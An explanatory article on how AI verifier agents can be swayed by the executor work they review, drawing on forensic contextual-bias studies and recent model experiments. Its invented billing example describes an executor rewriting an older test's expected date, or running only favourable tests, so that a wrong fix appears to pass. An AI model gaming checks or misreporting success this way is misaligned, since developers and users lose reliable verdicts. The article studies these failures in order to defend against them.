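# Protecting AI verifier agents from contamination by the work they review

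## What an AI verifier does and how its judgment can be contaminated

An AI verifier is a language model, or an agent built on one, that decides whether the work of another AI agent, the executor, is acceptable. Both usually have tools for reading and editing files, running programs and searching the web. The executor works until it judges its task finished, then hands over an artifact, such as a code change, a report or an answer. Depending on the verifier's verdict, the artifact may go to users or back for repair. Developers also use verdicts as rewards for training new models. If the verifier accepts convincing but false reports of success, this training rewards the model for writing them, as Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues warn in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026).

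The two agents typically work in a loop. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system called VeriMAP, in which a planning model splits a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one before any work begins. Some checks are short programs and others are instructions in plain language. An executor does the subtask, and a verifier applies every check to the output. If any check fails, the subtask fails, and the verifier returns its reasons so the executor can try again. By default, the executor gets three attempts before the planner draws up a new plan.

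How much a verifier helps depends largely on the checks it uses. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, a similar team of agents with no verifier solved 28.38%. Adding a generic verifier, which checked work only against the subtask's instruction, did not change that figure, while VeriMAP solved 40.54%. On school mathematics, however, the same generic verifier raised the score from 57.2% to 87%.

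An executor also tests its own work as it goes. In its training course, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes this testing from a verifier's final check. The final check takes place in a fresh session, which is a new model conversation that contains none of the history of how the work was produced.

Separate reviewing agents are now common in software companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer reads every pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer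 also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. The reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes much of the code.

Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every internal pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Humans still decide whether to approve each one. Outside code, *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows a grading agent that checks a business brief by opening every page the brief cites. The agent sent one draft back because it cited a company's earnings press release where the grading criteria required the annual or quarterly report.

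### What a verifier can read

Designers have to decide what the verifier receives. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, distinguishes four things: the task statement, the initial state of the environment (its files and data before the work), the trajectory (the messages and tool calls of the attempt) and the final state. For each benchmark, a contract specifies which of the last three the verifier gets. Sanayei and colleagues also treat the executor's closing message to the user as a separate input.

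A trajectory often contains both a trace and reasoning. The trace records the executor's actions and what its tools returned. The reasoning is the text in which the executor works out or explains its answer. The same file may contain a log entry showing that a test program ran and a paragraph arguing that the fix is correct, but only the paragraph is an argument for accepting the work.

In an invented example, a billing program sends each customer a monthly invoice, counting months from the day the customer joined. For a customer who joined on 31 January, it calculates the next invoice date as 31 February, which rolls over to 3 March, and sends the invoice then. A clerk reports the error and asks for the invoice to go out on the last day of any month that is too short. The executor rewrites the date function, adds a test for February, runs the tests and reports that it has fixed the error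 and all tests pass.

The fix is wrong. The new function dates each invoice one month after the previous one, using the last day of the month if the month is too short. The February invoice now correctly goes out on 28 February, but the next one goes out on 28 March, so the customer's billing day has permanently moved from the 31st to the 28th.

A verifier of this change could read any of the following.

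| Item | Content in the billing case | Who wrote or chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The clerk's report and request | The clerk |
| Initial state | Code, tests and test database before the change | Earlier developers |
| Artifact | New date function, its comments, the February test | The executor |
| Older tests | Checks on invoice dates in other months | Earlier developers, unless the executor edited them |
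| Test results | A list of passes and failures | The test program, running the tests the executor chose |
| Trace | Commands, files opened, output returned | Logging software, recording actions the executor chose |
| Final state | Files, settings and test database after the change | Programs acting on the executor's commands, over what was there before |
| Retrieved documents | The company's billing rules | Other staff, though the executor picked the pages |
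| Reasoning | The diagnosis and the case for the fix | The executor |
| Final report | "Fixed. All tests pass." | The executor |

Only the task description and a saved copy of the initial state are wholly free of the executor's influence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this distinction into a verifier for agents that operate computers. It labels evidence "attested" when it is an observation of the state of the task, such as a fresh read of a file, and "asserted" when it records what the executor intended or claimed. A completion message is asserted evidence, so the verifier can use it to decide where to look but not, by itself, to establish that the executor met a requirement. The labels do not show who could have changed the thing observed, so a fresh read of a test file is attested even if the executor has just rewritten the file.

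### Two routes of contamination

The material a verifier reads can sway its judgment. Suppose the executor's reasoning says: "The date overflows in short months, so the function must fall back to the last day." This diagnosis is true but incomplete. A verifier that starts from it will probably check that the function falls back correctly in February, then accept the change. A verifier that starts from the clerk's request might instead list a year of invoice dates and notice the wrong one, 28 March. The executor need not have meant to mislead anyone. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes the same mechanism in an agent that re-examines its own change, where the builder's diagnosis "anchors" the second look. Forensic scientists call the general effect contextual bias, a change in a judgment caused by information that should not bear on it.

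The evidence itself can also contaminate the verifier's judgment, because the executor may have selected or altered it before the verifier sees it. Suppose one of the older tests expects an invoice on 31 March. The original program passed this test because it counted from the joining date, but the new function fails it. The executor decides that the test is out of date, changes the expected date to 28 March and reruns all the tests, which now pass. A verifier that reads only the results sees no sign of trouble, however skeptical it is and however little it knows of the executor's reasoning. The executor could get the same clean result without editing anything, by running only the February tests.

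A remedy for one route may do nothing for the other. Hiding the executor's explanation does not restore the March test. Locking the test files protects the March test, but a persuasive diagnosis can still narrow the verifier's attention where no test covers the fault. The routes also overlap in the artifact, because a code comment such as "handles all month lengths" reaches even a verifier that never sees the executor's reasoning.

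### Missed errors and independent checks

A verifier can err by accepting wrong work (a false acceptance) or rejecting correct work (a false rejection). Sun and colleagues measured false acceptances on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A model that judged each run in a single pass accepted 27.9% of the runs that had failed. Their verifier, which searches for evidence, accepted 13.9%, though it gave no verdict on about 22% of all cases.

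A verifier can also accept faulty work without being contaminated. In an account of building long-running agents, an engineer at Anthropic describes a separate evaluator that found real faults in early runs, then explained them away as unimportant and approved the work. But a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, according to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

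Suppose 20 of 100 changes are wrong and a verifier misses 25% of the wrong ones, letting 5 through. If reading the executor's explanation contaminates its judgment and raises its miss rate to 60%, it lets 12 through.

The obvious response is to add a second verifier, and its value depends on conditional independence. Two verifiers are conditionally independent, given that the work is wrong, if knowing that one missed the error tells nothing about whether the other will miss it. In that case:

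P(both miss | work is wrong) = P(first misses | work is wrong) × P(second misses | work is wrong)

The condition after the bar matters because we need to know whether the verifiers miss the same wrong changes. Two good verifiers will agree on most changes simply because both accept correct work, and that agreement is harmless. In the invented case, adding a second independent verifier that also misses 25% of wrong changes reduces the 5 false acceptances to 1.25 on average, since 20 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25. If the verifiers' errors are fully correlated, both miss the same 5 changes, so the second verifier prevents no false acceptances.

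Suppose both verifiers read the executor's explanation and each misses 60%. Even if they were otherwise independent, 20 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2 wrong changes would get through on average, more than a single verifier lets through without the explanation. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because an argument that misleads one model may well mislead the other in the same way. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, from the same course, makes the stronger claim that a second agent's chance of an independent find "approaches zero" if it sees the same story and does the same work. The slides present this as a rule for deciding when a second agent is worth using, but give no measurement for it.

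If a change must pass both verifiers, adding the second also increases the number of correct changes rejected. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the 80 correct changes, independently of the other, one verifier alone rejects 8 and the two together reject about 15.

Real models fall well short of independence even when none of them has read another's explanation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of votes:

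effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Item difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

Judging sentence pairs is very different from reviewing a billing program, and newer models have overtaken the ones Kohli tested. Better models may not solve the problem, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that this happened more often between models that were individually accurate and between models from the same developer. Using a fresh session of the executor's own model therefore removes the shared explanation but not the shared blind spots. Comparing the verifiers' answers will not always expose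 those blind spots because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are shared and internally consistent produce no contradictions.

### Four views on protecting the verdict

Designers and researchers disagree about how to protect the verifier. Some would show it only the finished work and the standard that work has to meet, so that the executor's account cannot steer it. Others would give it the full record of what the executor did, because the finished work alone may not show how the result was produced. A third approach releases information in a fixed order and has the verifier record a judgment before each release. A fourth, which draws on computer-security models of integrity, focuses on who may change the evidence and would prevent the executor from rewriting anything the verdict depends on.

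## Forensic evidence that context changes expert judgments

Hiding part of the record from a verifier is worthwhile only if irrelevant information can sway a competent judge. Forensic scientists have tested this directly. Their laboratories also have a verification step, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Much of the research concerns fingerprints. An examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person, then reports an identification (both came from the same finger), an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

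### Experiments on fingerprint and DNA examiners

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they themselves had declared matches in real cases years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification, which implied that the prints did not match. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept the original answer. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that knowing of an earlier error can make experts less likely to declare a match.

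Each examiner's judgment was compared with his or her own earlier one, so differences in skill cannot explain the result. But examiners sometimes change their minds without new contextual information. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs each after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Four of the five examiners given new context changed their answers, and three of those changes were complete reversals, far more than this background rate would produce. Five people are too few to show how large the effect is in general.

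The background rate matters more for another early experiment, in which Dror and David Charlton told examiners that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments. The six examiners made only 24 judgments with this information, so 17% is four judgments. If examiners change one judgment in ten even without such information, four or more changes in 24 would happen by chance about one time in five. The 17% figure is often quoted, but it is weak evidence by itself.

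Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) studied a mixture of several people's DNA from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and implicated others, and they concluded that they could not exclude another suspect as a contributor. The researchers gave the same data, without this background, to 17 analysts at a different laboratory. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive. The background may have swayed the original analysts, but their laboratory also had its own practices, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the background. The 17 analysts also disagreed with one another, which shows how much discretion a DNA mixture leaves to the analyst.

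Curley and colleagues cite a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. The effect is therefore not limited to fingerprints, though the number of studies does not show how often context changes a conclusion in ordinary casework.

Stewart and Kukucka report that irrelevant information had a stronger effect when the evidence was ambiguous, as with difficult fingerprints, distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. Curley and colleagues' explanation is that the stronger the evidence, the less an expectation can change the decision. A laboratory whose cases are mostly easy could therefore find almost no bias on average and still have a serious problem in the few hard cases, where a second opinion matters most.

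Experience does not appear to be a dependable defense against bias. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) argues that expertise can even strengthen bias, because experts rely more on expectations and attend more selectively. It also reports that fingerprint examiners see information about a suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases, and warns that trying hard to ignore such information may increase its influence.

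### Experiments on face recognition

Two experiments in 2025 had larger samples, though the participants were members of the public recruited online. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to act as forensic examiners and compare a surveillance image of a criminal with three faces that a search program had supposedly returned. All three were lookalikes, so the right answer was "none of them".

In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each face a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, presented as coming from a machine. Participants rated the face with the top score as more similar, at an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. Yet they were no more likely to identify that face as the criminal: the three scores drew 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of the identifications.

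In the other task, each face came with a randomly assigned biographical detail. One man was said to have committed similar crimes, one to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one to have served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often misidentified whichever man was said to have committed similar crimes. The overall effect on their similarity ratings was weaker than in the score task and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Most participants also remembered the details poorly when tested, so the experiment may not precisely measure the effect on attentive readers.

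Curley and colleagues had 195 people each watch 36 short clips of someone walking along a corridor. Participants were shown a face and asked whether it belonged to the person in the clip, and were sometimes told beforehand that it did or did not match. When the face was the right one, being told that it matched made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants who scored higher on face recognition were no less influenced by the statements, but only one scored at the level that earlier research associates with exceptional ability.

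Accuracy rose in exactly the trials where the statement was true, so participants could have scored better by believing it, without looking any harder at the face. Curley and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers showed people made-up answers from a face-recognition program and asked them to ignore the answers, which still influenced their decisions.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI Laboratory identified the print on 19 March as Brandon Mayfield's, and agents arrested Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the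 print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day.

The error began with a real resemblance. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven features on the latent print and ran a computer search, which returned Mayfield's print among the closest candidates. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that as many as ten features lay in roughly corresponding positions on both men's fingers. A search of a huge database tends to turn up such resemblances because the program returns the most similar prints on file.

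After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked in the latent print, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's. Investigators later compared his original readings of those five with Daoud's finger and found that four had been correct. Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement, five of which had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The investigators called this circular reasoning, because the examiner used the known print to interpret the blurred one and then treated his interpretation as evidence of a match. Green told them that he routinely ignored his earlier markings when he compared prints, so nothing prompted him to ask why his readings had changed.

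Three more experts endorsed the result:

| Expert | Role | What the expert already knew |
|---|---|---|
| John Massey | Formal verifier, a retired FBI examiner working under contract | That an FBI examiner had made an identification |
| Michael Wieners | Head of the unit, who reviewed the result informally | The conclusions of both Green and Massey |
| Kenneth Moses | Independent expert whom the court appointed after the arrest | That the FBI had identified Mayfield |

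Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning. After the error, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, which concluded that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations.

The Office of the Inspector General was more cautious and did not find sufficient evidence that the verification procedures had caused the error. Massey did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, yet made the same mistake. This is a good argument against workplace pressure as the explanation but a weaker one against expectation, since Moses also knew which answer he was checking. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the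 Bureau's identification". The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion too but disputed it in a report on 13 April, so although knowing an answer makes agreement more likely, it does not compel it.

Irrelevant context more visibly affected the FBI's response to that dispute. When the laboratory first identified Mayfield, its examiners did not know his religion. By April they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have looked again with more skepticism if the suspect had not had this background. The investigators concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though the resemblance of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more.

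### What the FBI changed

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes a substantially different procedure that required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. If they noticed something new during the comparison, they marked it on a second photograph and left the first record intact. This is close to sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records a judgment before receiving each new piece of information.

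Before the error, examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult with them. If a verifier declined to confirm an identification, a supervisor could find another without documenting the refusal. Under the new rules, supervisors chose the verifier, who had to record an independent examination on unmarked photographs. But ordinary verifiers still received the first examiner's documentation, and knew that examiner's conclusion and which finger was in question.

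The FBI reserved blind verification mainly for cases that depended on a single latent print, where it judged the risk of error greatest. The blind verifier came from a different team and received unmarked photographs instead of the search program's screen images, which would have shown that the computer had proposed a match. The laboratory also sent exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification. If it had sent only identifications, verifiers would have known the original conclusion in every case. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the original conclusion from the materials they received.

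An internal review team had proposed a more elaborate scheme with decoy prints, but the laboratory found suitable decoys difficult and slow to prepare. Blinding therefore required extra work even in an organization with a strong reason to want it. The changes also do not provide a before-and-after test of accuracy. According to slides from NIST, the US standards agency, a review of earlier FBI cases that rested on a single print from a database search found no other false identifications. Because known errors were so rare, their absence after 2004 is little evidence of which safeguard worked.

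### Direct tests of verification

Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim (2009) tested the verification stage. They gave some fingerprint experts another examiner's conclusions before the comparison, and led one group to believe that these came from an internationally known expert. A control group received no conclusions. Unexpectedly, the experts who knew the conclusions made fewer definitive judgments and fewer errors than the control group. Laypeople in a similar experiment tended to follow wrong conclusions. The result for experts is the strongest experimental evidence against assuming that a verifier who knows the answer will simply repeat it. However, experts who know they are in a study may be unusually careful, and more inconclusive answers would also mean more missed matches.

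*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a field study of firearms examiners as the only empirical study of verification in that discipline. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind to the first's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Because the study used real cases, the correct answers were unknown, so some of the additional disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiners. The result still establishes that agreement from a verifier who knows the first conclusion is weaker confirmation than it appears.

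Scurich and Albright would abandon non-blind verification, citing a failure in a 2023 proficiency test of bullet comparison. None of the questioned bullets came from the gun at issue, yet examiners made false identifications in about 19% of the comparisons that were not trivially easy. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One examiner who made a false identification had passed the conclusion to a colleague for non-blind verification, and the colleague agreed. Scientific American describes a similar failure in casework at the Rhode Island crime laboratory, where non-blind verification compounded a false match between cartridge cases that visibly came from different guns.

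Researchers need cases with known answers to measure how well a blind check works. In a 2011 study by Ulery's team, 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly identified 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. The researchers then checked whether other participants, working independently on the same pairs, had made the same mistakes, and found that a blind second examination would have caught all the false identifications and most of the false exclusions.

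That result depends on examiners making different mistakes, and a second AI verifier needs the same conditional independence. The Mayfield prints were so alike that a blind verifier might well have made the mistake too.

### Does context make experts more accurate?

Some researchers object that context can improve judgment. A confession makes it more likely that a suspect left the print, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. Lee Curley, who later led the corridor experiment, and a different group of co-authors argued that judgments influenced by irrelevant context "may even promote accurate decision-making".

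Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, answers by separating the examiner's accuracy from the value of the examiner's evidence. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they have the same source, A the hypothesis that they have different sources, and C a piece of context. The context is irrelevant to the examiner's task if it changes neither of the probabilities that the examiner has to assess:

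p(E | H) = p(E | H, C) and p(E | A) = p(E | A, C)

A curved surface is relevant because it changes how a print from the same finger would look, while a confession is irrelevant because the ridges would look the same without it. In the billing example, the rule that a customer keeps the same billing day is relevant to a verifier because it determines which dates a correct program should produce. The executor's confidence in the new function does not affect those dates.

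An irrelevant confession can lower how much similarity an examiner requires before declaring a match. To estimate how a lower threshold affects accuracy, Thompson fitted a statistical model to the 2011 data from Ulery's team. In the model, prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap. Examiners in the study behaved as if their threshold for an identification was 2.97 standard deviations above the average similarity of prints from different fingers. At that threshold, they were about 500 times as likely to declare an identification when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cut the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.00 cut it to about 39. The ratio falls because a lower threshold multiplies the very small rate of false identifications but only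 slightly raises the already high rate of true ones.

Thompson then imagined a legal system in which the only evidence besides the examiner's comes from an eyewitness, who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and convicts half the time if the eyewitness identifies the suspect and the examiner is undecided. The thresholds for exclusion and identification move down together.

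| Threshold for identification | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 53.2% | 0.61% |
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.61% |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 3.48% |
| 2.00 | 74.4% | 6.30% |

Lowering the threshold in Thompson's model from 3.00 to 2.00 convicts about a fifth more of the guilty and almost four times as many of the innocent. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, treat this as refuting the claim that context helps. But in Thompson's results, the best threshold depends on how many suspects are guilty. If a false conviction counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the lowest threshold gives the best overall outcome when 90% of suspects are guilty, and the highest does when only 10% are.

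The objection therefore holds in a limited form, because a judge who knows that most cases are sound may do better overall by being easier to convince. Thompson replies that examiners are badly placed to make this adjustment, because they hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be slanted. There is also a danger of double counting, because a jury that hears about a confession and a fingerprint match will treat them as two separate pieces of evidence, even if the confession helped produce the match.

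The part of the argument about double counting seems the most useful for AI verification. A developer who reads an executor's confident report and then a verifier's approval will probably treat the approval as additional evidence. If the verifier approved partly because of the report, the developer has counted the report twice. The developer can account for the executor's usual success rate when deciding what to release, but needs a verdict that wasn't already influenced by that rate.

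### What carries over to language models

Thompson's threshold argument applies to any verifier, human or AI, that accepts work above some level of apparent quality, provided that good and bad work overlap roughly as the argument assumes. The role of ambiguity probably carries over to AI verifiers too, at least as a guide to testing, because an experiment that uses only obvious faults could miss an effect that appears with subtle ones.

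The sizes of the effects in humans, such as the fivefold difference among firearms examiners, do not predict the sizes in language models, where some of the causes may be absent. Massey and Wieners had colleagues and reputations, and Dror attributes bias partly to how the human brain filters information. A model might be more or less susceptible to an executor's explanation than a person, and only experiments on models can determine which.

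Such experiments are much easier to run on models than on people. A person cannot unlearn a confession, so researchers had to disguise examiners' old cases or wait seven months before a retest. A developer can give a model the same code change in two fresh sessions, once with the executor's explanation and once without it. Repeating both versions many times would also show how often the verdict changes on identical input, the background rate that made the 17% figure hard to interpret.

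The same property makes blind verification easy to set up. The FBI needed an examiner from another team and a supervisor to prepare the package, while a developer can leave the explanation out of the verifier's input. But in the Mayfield case the most damaging influence on Green was the known print, which he needed to make a comparison. An AI verifier likewise has to read the executor's code at some point, and the code reflects the executor's diagnosis even after the developer has removed every sentence defending it.

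## Showing the verifier only the finished work

The simplest way to blind a verifier is to leave the executor's account out of its input. A developer pastes only the artifact into a fresh session and asks the verifier to find errors. In the billing example, the verifier would get the new date function and its February test, but not the diagnosis, the commands or the message that all tests pass.

A verifier that works inside the executor's session sees a history in which the model has already settled on a diagnosis, chosen a design and reported success. To report a serious error, it has to contradict its own earlier statements. A verifier in a fresh session has no earlier statements to defend. It also has no explanation of why an odd-looking step is correct, so it has to work that out from the code, as any later reader would.

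Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Review* that a typical working session runs to more than 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), while an artifact and the review instructions take about 5,000. The difference matters because models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and they use material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end. The separate review can also cost less than continuing the original session.

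Song compares the practice to code review by a colleague and to peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a colleague also has different training and experience, while a fresh session of the executor's model has the same blind spots as the executor.

### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Separate sessions of the same model then planted five errors in each artifact: a factual mistake, an internal contradiction, a mismatch with the real environment, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an omission. For example, one altered function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The model then looked for the 150 errors, reviewing each artifact three times under each of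 four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

Song scored each review by its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A verifier that reported every line as an error would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would be low. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of about 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%.

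| Condition | What the verifier saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Artifact and the user's original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

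In the first version of the paper, Song reported that a fresh session with only the artifact beat all three alternatives. In the revised version, after averaging the runs and correcting for the number of comparisons, Song found that the fresh session was significantly better only than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). It was not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26) or a fresh session with the request (p = 0.057).

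The change came partly from an audit of the records. The original session included three runs of single reviews. In one of them, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced those descriptions, so he excluded the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two, so including it had made the original session look worse. With the run included, the fresh session would still have been significantly better than a single review (p = 0.043).

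Even the surviving result needs some caution. The fresh session scored highest only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and in the third run it was level with the second review in the original session. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while the original-session reviews were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions and could have missed some correct findings in English. The experiment supports doing a second review in a fresh session rather than the original one, but it doesn't establish that a fresh session beats asking the executor once to check its own work.

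### Including the original request

The verifier with the best score did not know what the user had asked for, but the evidence that the request itself contaminates the review is weak. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same artifacts to models from other developers, with and without the request. Withholding the request barely changed the F1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (32.1% instead of 32.3%), but raised it from 26.8% to 29.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24.0% to 27.0% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test whether these changes were significant, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings.

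The planted errors are also the kind a verifier can recognize without seeing the user's request. For example, counting Saturday as a working day is wrong in almost any business calendar. The faulty billing function, however, sends each invoice one month after the last, which is a coherent rule and is wrong only because it conflicts with the clerk's request and the company's billing rules. A verifier that saw only the function could reasonably approve it.

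The request is relevant by the test Thompson applied to fingerprint examiners, because it changes what correct work would look like. A workable form of this approach therefore gives the verifier the artifact and the standard it has to meet, but withholds the executor's account of how well the artifact meets that standard.

### Repeating the review

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether several fresh sessions work better than one, using the same artifacts and the same model. After a first session reviewed the artifact, a second session reviewed it again. The second session received either the artifact alone, the artifact with questions that followed from the first review, or the artifact with both questions and answers. The answers came from another fresh session that stood in for the author but had seen only the artifact and the questions.

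| Reviews | F1 | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.376 | 2.64 | 5.23 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 0.303 | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| Two, with questions only | 0.293 | 2.96 | 9.17 |
| Two, with the artifact only | 0.263 | 3.10 | 9.70 |

A second review with questions and answers found a few more real errors but raised the number of false findings by 62%. According to Song, this happens because the first review finds the easy errors, and a verifier that is asked to find more reports speculative ones.

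The March 2026 version of this paper still cites two figures from the first version of the earlier one as evidence that a fresh session beats a single review in the original session. The first, an F1 of 24.6% for the single review, includes the run that Song later excluded. The second, a p-value of 0.008, comes from the first run alone, and the advantage does not hold across runs. The comparisons in the table do not depend on either figure, because they come from new sessions separate from the one that produced the work. The paper also concludes that separating the review from the original conversation is "necessary and sufficient", but the new experiment cannot support that because no verifier in it worked in the original session. The score of 0.376 does not show an improvement on the earlier 28.6% either, because Song had adapted the matching program to Korean grammar and it now recognized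 more of the correct findings.

Two independent reviews scored worse than one partly because of the scoring method. Song pooled both sessions' findings and counted a second report of the same error against precision. Without that penalty, the averages in the table imply an F1 gap of about 0.06 instead of 0.11. Independent repetition also raised recall from 53% to 62%. A developer about to release a change to a payment system might accept lower precision in exchange for that recall, though one who has to investigate every finding may not. In a separate analysis, Song kept only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews shared, and F1 rose slightly, to 0.393.

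A pilot for the experiment also showed how extra text can divert a verifier. Some verifiers that received the questions and answers began to criticize the answers. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the conversation, not the artifact. Song told the verifiers to use the answers just for reference, but the average number of false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5.

### How models rate their own actions

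Song's conditions differed in several ways at once, including the length of the input and the language of the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated one part of the problem by keeping the action the same and changing its place in the conversation. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

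In the main coding test, models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench. The benchmark's own tests determined which patches worked. Each model then rated the correctness of each patch in one of three positions: in the same response as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means every good patch is rated higher than every bad one.

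The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in the new context, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. This means the model rated a bad patch above a good one in about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. Uniform leniency could not produce this difference, because adding a point to every rating would not change the order of the patches. Ratings rose more for bad patches, where accuracy mattered most, than for good ones.

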